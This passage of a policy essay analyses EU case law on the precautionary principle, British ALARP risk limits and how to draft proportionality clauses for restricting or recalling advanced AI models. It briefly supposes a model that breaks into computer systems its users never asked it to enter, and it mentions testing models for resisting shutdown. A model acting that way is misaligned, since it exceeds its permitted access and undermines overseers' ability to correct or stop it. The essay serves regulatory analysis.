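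Bayer and Syngenta, which made the insecticides, asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the restrictions, and Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The companies argued that the assessment was rushed, the risks were hypothetical and the Commission had not studied the economic damage. The court rejected every argument, according to its press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

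The governing law made the Commission's task easier. Since 2011, EU rules had required that approved pesticides have no unacceptable effects on bee colonies, and were meant to make industry demonstrate this. The Commission therefore had to show only that the substances no longer met the conditions for approval, not that they were destroying colonies across Europe. The General Court also stated that environmental protection takes precedence over economic considerations and can justify even substantial losses for some businesses. On this point, EU case law leans toward precaution, contrary to the charge of permissiveness.

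Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, question the Court's distinction between risk assessment, which it treats as technical, and risk management, which it treats as political. Because of the Commission's deadline, EFSA finished its assessment before new testing guidance was ready. The applicants said this produced the facile conclusion that some risks "could not be excluded". The Court replied that waiting for the guidance would have delayed the Commission in learning, even imprecisely, how dangerous the substances were.

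Bozzini and Stokes are right that setting a deadline is a political choice that affects the science. An AI regulator that gave evaluators three weeks would get a less certain answer than one that gave them a year, and could then cite the uncertainty as a reason for caution. A long deadline is biased against caution if the model stays in use during the evaluation.

The Court was lenient about costs too. It held that the Commission did not have to write a formal report or calculate the costs precisely, because precise calculation is impossible in most cases of scientific uncertainty. It was enough that officials had "acquainted" themselves with the positive and negative effects. Several member states had already suspended some uses of the insecticides, and none had reported harm to farm productivity or the environment. One company objected that the Commission had never investigated this and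 that "if one does not look one will not find". The Court allowed the Commission to treat the lack of reports as a sign that the harm was small or absent.

### Why the fipronil restrictions fell

On the same day, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. The Commission had limited its use to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions. The court ruled against the Commission because there had been no impact assessment comparing the consequences of restricting fipronil with those of doing nothing.

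This omission breached the precautionary principle, which had also justified the restrictions on neonicotinoids. The Court did not find that the fipronil restrictions were too strict, and the Commission could in theory have adopted them again after comparing costs and benefits. Together, the two judgments set a low requirement, under which officials must consider costs and benefits but an informal look can be enough.

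A separate ban on selling seeds treated with fipronil survived because BASF had no right to challenge it. BASF did not sell treated seeds, so the ban did not concern it directly. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that growers would notice no effect from BASF's partial victory because the company had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

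The duty to compare costs and benefits, like Article 5(4), burdens officials who restrict an activity but not those who propose nothing. The burden was small in the neonicotinoid case, but it may grow. Bozzini and Stokes report that the Commission's 2017 guidance for its staff calls for a proportionate impact assessment whenever a decision relies on the precautionary principle.

### A wider sample of decisions

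A few prominent cases might give a misleading picture of how the EU uses precaution. In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, Garnett and Parsons (2017) searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and selected eight laws, three decisions by the Council or the Commission, and four judgments in disputes between member states and the Commission. They rated each application of the principle from weak to strong, based on how severe the possible harm was, how much evidence supported it and what action followed.

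Garnett and Parsons rated three of the laws as strong, three as moderate and two as weak. One strong law requires companies to field-test genetically modified organisms before selling them. A weak one requires offshore oil and gas operators to reduce the risk of a major accident until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The decisions and judgments were more consistent, and five of the seven applied precaution weakly, requiring firm evidence before allowing a restriction. The strongest application was the judgment in the United Kingdom's challenge to the beef ban, which the Court decided on the same day as the farmers' case.

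The EU institution won in all four judgments. The Court upheld the Commission's beef ban but ruled against Denmark on fruit juice, the Netherlands on breakfast cereal and Germany on the classification of mineral wool. This fits the idea that judges are stricter with states than with the Commission, but the severity of the threat also differed between cases. BSE threatened people's lives, while the juice and the cereal posed little danger. Garnett and Parsons conclude that decision-makers required less evidence where the threat to human health was severe. Four judgments are too few to separate the two explanations.

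One of their ratings looks doubtful. They list a 2008 Council decision on antimicrobial treatments for poultry carcasses as the rejection of a ban, but according to its title, the Council rejected a Commission proposal on the use of these substances. If the proposal was to allow them, the decision was precautionary.

Garnett and Parsons chose their cases to illustrate different uses of the precautionary principle, so the sample cannot show how often courts uphold strict measures. It also leaves out lawsuits by companies, such as *Pfizer*. Syngenta funded the research while it was suing the Commission over neonicotinoids, though Garnett and Parsons say the views are their own. Their finding that EU legislation applies precaution inconsistently is also a common industry complaint, which is a reason to check their ratings but not to dismiss them.

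Even a complete collection of judgments would omit the measures that officials never proposed. Suppose officials consider 100 strict measures and drop 60 because their lawyers expect to lose in court. Companies challenge ten of the remaining 40, and judges uphold eight. Strict measures would then survive 80% of court challenges, even though fear of review had stopped most of them earlier. Some of those 60 might have been bad ideas, but nobody could tell that from the judgments either.

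### The power to withdraw an AI model

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to require providers of general-purpose AI models to meet their legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Every such measure must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about that risk at EU level. The article does not repeat this condition for a recall, but a court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for the harsher measure.

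The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises legally binding. The provider can therefore put a milder alternative on the record. If the provider offered to disable a model's dangerous feature, the Commission would need to explain why that was not enough.

Providers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code, they should assess and reduce systemic risks in proportion to those risks, and precaution is particularly important where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The proportionality passage is a scaling clause addressed to providers, so it would not help them much in challenging a recall. The Commission could cite the precaution passage, but it would still have to satisfy the courts' rule against conjecture.

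Suppose a model repeatedly breaks into computer systems that its users never asked it to enter. To defend a recall by the standards of the insecticide cases, the Commission would need an expert assessment, based on the best available data, of how likely this behavior is and how much damage it could do. It would have to explain why the danger exceeds what the EU is willing to accept. It would also have to compare the effects of a recall, including the disruption to hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, with those of leaving the model available. If limiting the model's internet access would remove the danger, a full recall would be hard to justify.

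The Commission would be in a weaker position than it was with neonicotinoids, because companies need approval before selling a pesticide, but the AI Act lets them release general-purpose models without it. The Commission could avoid some of this difficulty by relying on a breach of duty. If a company refused to carry out a required evaluation, the Commission could order it to comply without proving that the model was dangerous. A recall for the same breach would be easier to challenge, unless the missing evaluation left a serious risk unexamined.

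Judges may also have less scientific evidence to review. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that EU digital law measures risk mainly against fundamental rights and democratic values, because harms such as bias and misinformation are hard to quantify. They still see elements of precaution in the AI Act's list of banned practices and in its technical threshold for models with systemic risk.

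Their account fits discrimination or damage to public debate better than it fits a catastrophe. Researchers can test whether a model helps people build weapons or resists being shut down, and expert committees can examine the results much as they examined the bee studies. Judges reviewing a recall based on such tests would have a familiar kind of evidence, and more ways to distinguish a supported risk from conjecture than if the recall were based on a general threat to democracy.

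The provider of a recalled model could probably challenge the recall, but a business that had built its product on the model might face the same obstacle BASF did with treated seeds. A lawsuit might also take longer than the model's useful life. Bayer sued in August 2013, the General Court ruled in May 2018, and the European Court of Justice decided the appeal in May 2021. It would therefore matter most to an AI company whether a judge suspended the recall while the case was pending.

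### Why the test measure would be reviewed differently

A recall applies to one existing model, whereas the test measure would stop developers from training a whole class of models before there was anything to evaluate or withdraw. Article 93 is poorly suited to that, so the EU would probably need new legislation. A single member state might also try to adopt the measure, but courts would review it much more closely.

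| Who acts | What a court would mainly check | Hardest point to defend |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislature, through a new law | Whether the test measure is manifestly inappropriate and the risk has scientific support | Evidence about models that nobody has trained |
| European Commission, by recalling one model | Whether the AI Act's conditions are met, and whether officials made a manifest error or ignored the consequences | Evidence that this particular model is dangerous |
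| One member state, through a national law | Whether the state has justified the restriction with detailed evidence | Why national action is needed in a field that EU law already covers |

The broadest of these measures could therefore receive the lightest review. A recall by the Commission affects one company, while the test measure might delay every developer of the largest models for two years. But the test measure would come from the legislature, which has more political authority than the Commission. An opponent of the test measure might do better to persuade the European Parliament than to rely on a court to strike the law down.

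This advantage is not guaranteed, because the "manifestly inappropriate" standard in the beef case came from agricultural policy, and judges might look more closely at a law that stops research throughout an industry. Developers could invoke their right to property and their freedom to conduct a business. Bayer and Syngenta invoked the same rights without success, but the restrictions they contested covered particular uses of three substances. Developers might also have to bring their case through a national court, as the British farmers did, because companies have only limited rights to challenge EU legislation directly.

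Judges who defer to the legislature leave its choice in place, whether that is a halt or a reporting duty, so deference would not help supporters of the test measure if the EU decided against it. A group that considered the AI Act too weak could argue that the Act breaches the precautionary principle, but *Blaise* suggests that this argument would fail as long as the Act gave authorities enough information to assess the risks.

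### Texts without a judge

No court plays a comparable role for the Hiroshima Principles, because they are voluntary and no treaty empowers a court to enforce them. If a developer claims its precautions are "commensurate to the risks" and a government disagrees, neither can get a binding ruling on what the phrase requires.

The documents also have no rules on the burden of proof or on how far a reviewer should defer to the decision-maker. If a court heard a dispute over a government's own binding AI law, it might consult the Hiroshima text as evidence of what governments regarded as responsible conduct, but it would decide the case under that law.

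## How to draft clauses that leave room for strict measures

No court decides what "commensurate to the risks" requires in a voluntary text, and under binding law judges often accept the legislature's balance. Much therefore depends on how drafters word the clause. They can remove some of the ways in which proportionality favors permission, though each remedy has drawbacks and can be misused in its own way.

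| Drafting choice | Source of tilt it removes | What it costs | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk limit that benefits cannot override | Large promised benefits excuse any danger | Society loses useful systems that exceed the limit | Developers split a project into parts that each stay below it |
| Precautions may stop only at gross disproportion | Spending stops as soon as costs pass estimated benefits | Safety costs more than plain cost-benefit analysis supports | Regulators demand large sacrifices for tiny gains |
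| Burden of proof on the developer | Missing evidence counts against the restriction | Safe projects wait | Regulators ask for impossible proof |
| Severity before likelihood | Officials set aside disasters because they are improbable | Common, smaller harms get less attention | Campaigners invent ever worse disasters |
| Temporary halt with a review date | Officials reject a halt because it might never end | Repeated reviews and uncertainty for investors | Officials renew it automatically, or developers wait it out |

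### A limit that benefits cannot override

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable and the lowest as broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if the people responsible have made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that takes cost into account. A draft of HSE's guidance in the files of UKOPA (2004), an association of pipeline operators, rules out an activity in the top region "irrespective of cost" unless someone can modify the activity to reduce the risk.

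HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives figures for the boundaries. The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for the benefit of society. A one in a million chance of death per year is broadly acceptable for both. Under a separate criterion for major industrial sites, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

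The separate criterion covers dangers that don't show up in an average. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant, and an accident that would kill 50 of them is expected once in 2,000 years. Each resident's average risk of dying in it is 1 in 400,000 a year, far below the individual limit, but the accident is still too frequent under the separate criterion.

These figures are extremely demanding when applied to AI. If the assumed 1.0% chance of catastrophe is spread over ten years, everyone on Earth faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. Even under the permanent ban, which leaves a 0.85% chance, the risk would be more than eight times the limit. If the accident criterion also tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, a catastrophe that killed 8.2 billion people would be tolerable only once in 820 billion years. Nobody could show that any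 policy met such a standard. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial sites, and a guide available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, cautions that other industries may have different limits from nuclear power.

A legislature would therefore have to choose its own limit for AI. That choice is political, as it was in Britain, where HSE based the accident criterion on the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged that danger barely tolerable after improvements.

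A limit, like a probability cut-off, is easy to evade if it applies to each project separately. HSE's accident criterion avoids this by applying to all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company controls at one site, taken together. An AI limit would similarly have to cover the combined risk from all large training runs.

People may also make the opposite mistake and treat a rough guide as an exact rule. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to apply with common sense and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often matters more. Industry nonetheless uses the document widely, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies get such targets wrong. An AI developer could satisfy a numerical limit simply by guessing a low figure for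 its risk.

### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

In the middle region, British law favors safety. Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the risk is compared with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. As quoted by HSE, the judgment lets an employer omit a precaution only if the employer proves a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

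The courts have not said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no fixed formula. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a company can refuse a precaution only if its costs are more than three times its benefits. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

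HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The expected benefit of preventing those casualties over the plant's 25-year life is £9,283. Because the consequences are so grave, HSE multiplies this figure by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

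HSE also allows for poor data. Some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a company that refused a £200,000 precaution at this plant would not have a compelling case merely because the cost was about twice the £93,000. It would have to show that it had used cautious estimates. A company also cannot use cost-benefit analysis to defend an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice.

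The factor can change whether the test measure passes. If the United States paid the whole $2 trillion and discounted later benefits at 7%, each American life saved would cost about $12 million. This is 1.7 times the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, so the measure would fail an ordinary comparison but pass with a factor of 2.

Multiplying a measure's benefit by a factor is harder to defend when the measure also causes deaths. In the example where delay holds up medical advances, the measure saves 8.2 million people, but 12 million die because of the delay. A factor of 2 would approve it, and a factor of 10 would approve it even if the delay killed 80 million. It is reasonable to spend extra money to prevent a death, but much less reasonable to let several patients die to prevent one other death. HSE's rules do not address this because they count only the company's own costs. A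 clause for AI should count the patients who die because of the delay and apply the factor only to monetary costs.

Gross disproportion has also become controversial in Britain. In *Quantum v Baker*, a judge called it an "unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report found that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written for the prime minister, recommends asking instead what is proportionate to the level of risk. The taskforce's chair, John Fingleton, blames high costs and delays partly on risk aversion in a system that punishes failure.

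Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes a Treasury statement that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Drafters who copy the British test would therefore be copying one that Britain is changing. However, the complaint is that people apply the test too cautiously to a mature industry with decades of operating records, which AI developers don't have.

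### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act set a stricter standard than gross disproportion. Article 9 required providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and it did not mention cost. The remaining risk also had to be "acceptable".

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, call this duty unworkable because a provider can always add another safeguard and the draft gave no principle for deciding when to stop. They point to medical devices, where in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh costs. Its drafters then clarified that in Europe there was no room for "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop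 reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

In practice, manufacturers showed that they had done everything possible by matching the "state of the art", which seems to mean little more than good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino fear that the same would happen with AI and that the largest companies would set the standard. They cite Google's announcement, made to keep up with OpenAI, that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts. A duty that looks absolute could then be weaker than one that explicitly takes cost into account.

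They prefer the European Parliament's amendments, under which providers would deal with reasonably foreseeable risks and weigh precautions against a system's benefits. This approach borrows from negligence law, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they reduce the activity's usefulness. Lower speed limits save lives, for example, but a limit of five kilometers an hour would make cars much less useful.

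For catastrophic risk, the outcome depends on how costs and risks are weighted. If they counted equally, reasonableness would amount to the cost-benefit analysis under which the test measure passes or fails on a few uncertain forecasts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reject equal weights. They would resolve uncertainty in favor of precaution and suggest ALARP as a compromise. Some practitioners increase the disproportion factor steeply as the risk grows, an approach Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider well suited to AI's "fat tail" of improbable but very grave dangers.

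Their approach still allows a catastrophic risk if the benefit is large enough. They accept that a system may be too dangerous even after its provider has done everything feasible, but they weigh that danger against the system's benefits. On Bostrom's assumptions, a two-year delay loses about 124 million lives, fifteen times as many as the test measure saves, so the measure would fail even with a factor of 10. Someone who thinks no private company should be allowed to risk everyone's life, whatever it promises in return, also needs a fixed limit on risk.

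### Severity, likelihood and uncertainty

The Council of the EU proposed a different amendment, which would have limited risk management to the risks "most likely to occur". Fraser and Bello y Villarino say this was perhaps too narrow. The wording would have been especially bad for catastrophic risks, since a provider could have ignored a risk of human extinction because it was unlikely.

Putting severity first avoids this, but it can rank an imagined danger above one with a far higher expected toll. Suppose a developer can deal with only one danger at a time. There is a 20% chance that its system will fail in a hospital and kill five people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help someone build a weapon that kills a million. A critic also imagines, without evidence, a 1 in a trillion chance that the system will kill everyone. Ranking these dangers by likelihood puts the hospital failure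 first, while ranking them by severity puts the critic's scenario first, even though its expected toll is less than a hundredth of a death, compared with 1,000 deaths for the weapon.

A drafter can solve the problem by putting the evidence threshold before the ranking. The threshold excludes the unsupported story, and the weapon then ranks first. The developer still needs to address the hospital failure, because the ranking sets only the order in which the developer acts.

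Teichmann (2026) suggests in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* how to match controls to severity and uncertainty under the final Act. A control is appropriate if it works, given current technology, and reduces risk enough to justify its burden. Human oversight should become stricter as a system gains autonomy and can do more harm. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first might need people who can intervene immediately, whereas periodic audits might be enough for one that screens job applications. He sees the Act's bans as an application of the precautionary principle where a possible harm is severe and the science is unsettled.

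The final text of the Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". Teichmann interprets this as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so that a provider may stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. The Act does not use those words, and a court could read "technically feasible" more strictly and disregard cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase is workable only if the surrounding text also refers to reasonableness.

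Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of risk to fall over time, because providers must adopt better safeguards as engineers develop them. But he notes that if nobody yet knows how to remove a danger, a provider might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for now. That argument makes sense for a rare power cut, but for loss of control over advanced AI it would mean that the less anyone knows about preventing a catastrophe, the easier it is to justify running the risk. Teichmann partly answers this by adding that a system should not be deployed if the best available measures leave an unacceptable risk. His criteria therefore depend on somebody deciding what is unacceptable, which drafters could do by setting a fixed limit.

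### Putting the burden on the developer

Who bears the burden of proof, and what they must prove, can matter more than the standard itself. Suppose one law allows training unless the government shows that the chance of catastrophe is above 50%, while another forbids it unless the developer shows that the chance is below 0.1%. If the best estimate lies between those figures, as most published estimates of the danger from AI do, only the first law permits the training.

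Shifting the burden of proof to developers gives them a reason to look for dangers and pay for research on them. But a clause that required them to prove zero risk would in effect be a ban. Regulators should have to publish what evidence they would accept, and give reasons when they reject a developer's evidence.

Developers can also satisfy the burden only on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants safety cases to go back to being working documents for the companies that run nuclear plants, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The test measure relies entirely on safety cases and could have the same problem. An independent body could reduce this risk by running its own tests and questioning the engineers, which would take more time and expertise than reading a file.

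Technical standards can shift the burden of proof back to the regulator. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows officially recognized standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Teichmann considers this vital for legal certainty, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that technology insiders dominate the bodies that write the standards. A clause that requires developers to prove safety achieves little if they can do so by following rules they largely wrote themselves, so the presumption should not apply to catastrophic risks.

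### Halts with a review date

A temporary halt is easier to justify than a permanent one, and the Council of Europe's convention already requires governments to consider moratoriums. Drafters have to decide whether the halt lapses or continues if nobody acts by the review date. If it lapses, developers can wait it out, perhaps buying hardware in the meantime. If it continues, a measure that officials called temporary can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

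Fingleton's point about systems that punish failure suggests that officials will lean toward renewing halts. An official who lifts a halt shortly before a disaster will be blamed for it, but few people will trace the lack of a medicine to an official who renewed a halt. Making halts lapse automatically counteracts this tendency, but a divided legislature may then fail to renew a halt that most of its members support.

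The EU's ban on virginiamycin set a date for re-examination, but the British beef ban had none. A date alone is of little use if the halt also stops the research that would inform the review. The government would have to decide beforehand which results from smaller models would count for or against lifting the halt. For example, if better tests continue to find no models that resist being switched off, the case for renewal weakens.

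### Would such clauses produce needless bans?

Opponents of precaution are right to expect clauses like these to stop many harmless projects. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for approval, of which ten would cause a disaster. The reviewers refuse nine of those ten but also refuse a fifth of the 990 safe models. Of the 207 refusals, 198 (96%) are needless.

The proportion of false alarms does not show whether the rule is worthwhile. When each needless refusal costs $1 billion, the rule is worthwhile if the nine disasters it prevents would each have cost more than $22 billion. It would be a bad rule for models whose worst failures cost $1 billion. An error rate that is intolerable for ordinary software can therefore be acceptable for systems that might kill millions of people.

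Past bans are hard to use as evidence either way, because the harm is absent both when a ban works and when it is unnecessary. Defenders can credit the ban for the same outcome that critics cite to show that the fear was exaggerated. Evidence from places that did not adopt the ban can sometimes settle the matter, but not for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

The losses from false alarms are a good reason to make them shorter and less frequent. Better tests would let reviewers approve more of the safe models, review deadlines would limit the wait, and an expiry date would end a halt based on a mistaken theory.

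### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines these choices for the test measure.

1. Before comparing possible measures, the legislature shall publish the highest chance of a catastrophe from AI that it accepts, with its reasons.
2. Nobody may train a model above the computation threshold, or sell one trained elsewhere, until the Authority has accepted the developer's safety case.
3. The developer must show, by the kinds of evidence that the Authority has published, that the model and all other approved training together keep the danger within the accepted level. Expected benefits do not excuse exceeding it.
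4. Within that level, the developer must take every further precaution unless it shows that the financial cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It shall address the most severe scientifically supported dangers first.
5. The Authority shall decide within six months and give reasons.
6. This rule lapses after two years. The legislature may renew it for one year at a time after publishing an independent assessment of the danger, of milder measures, and of the lives and money that delay would cost.

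As worded, paragraphs 3 and 4 bind developers, so developers could not use them to argue that regulation itself is excessive. A developer could rely on paragraph 4 to refuse a very expensive precaution, but not to exceed the limit. The legislature weighs benefits for the rule as a whole, at adoption and at each renewal, so a developer cannot win approval by promising a benefit such as a cure for a disease.

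Under the clause, the government would still have to meet the evidence threshold in *Pfizer* before it could ask developers to prove anything. Paragraph 3 also needs more than a numerical limit, since no developer can measure its share of a 0.9% risk. The Authority would have to translate the limit into criteria that evaluators can check, such as whether a model's predecessors obeyed shutdown commands and how well the developer protects the weights.

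Paragraph 2 helps the measure meet the suitability test by covering models trained elsewhere, which gives companies less reason to move abroad. Under the necessity test, an accepted level of 0.9% would rule out reporting duties as an alternative, but not a package of milder rules that reached the same level without delaying anyone. Paragraph 6 requires the legislature to look for such a package at each renewal. Because paragraph 1 puts the level before the measure, it is harder to choose the measure first and invent a level to fit it.

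The outcome is less certain at the balancing stage. The expiry date and the route to approval support grading the restriction as moderate. On Alexy's three-grade scale with equal abstract weights, the measure then stands, but only if its premises are at least plausible.

If two years without the largest models would lead to 12 million deaths, the measure should fail however the clause is worded, because the disproportion factor applies only to money. The legislature could shorten the delay to less than 16 months, if reviewers could achieve the same reduction in risk in that time, or wait for better evidence about the medical benefits. If the delay would lead to only 7.2 million deaths, the factor could determine whether the measure passes. At a cost of $2 million per net life saved, the measure would fail an ordinary comparison that values a life at $1.5 million, but it would pass with a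 factor of 2.

An EU court would probably review the clause leniently, but one struck down most of the fipronil restrictions because there was no impact assessment. Paragraph 6 requires an assessment only at renewal, so the legislature should also publish the same kind of assessment when it adopts the rule.
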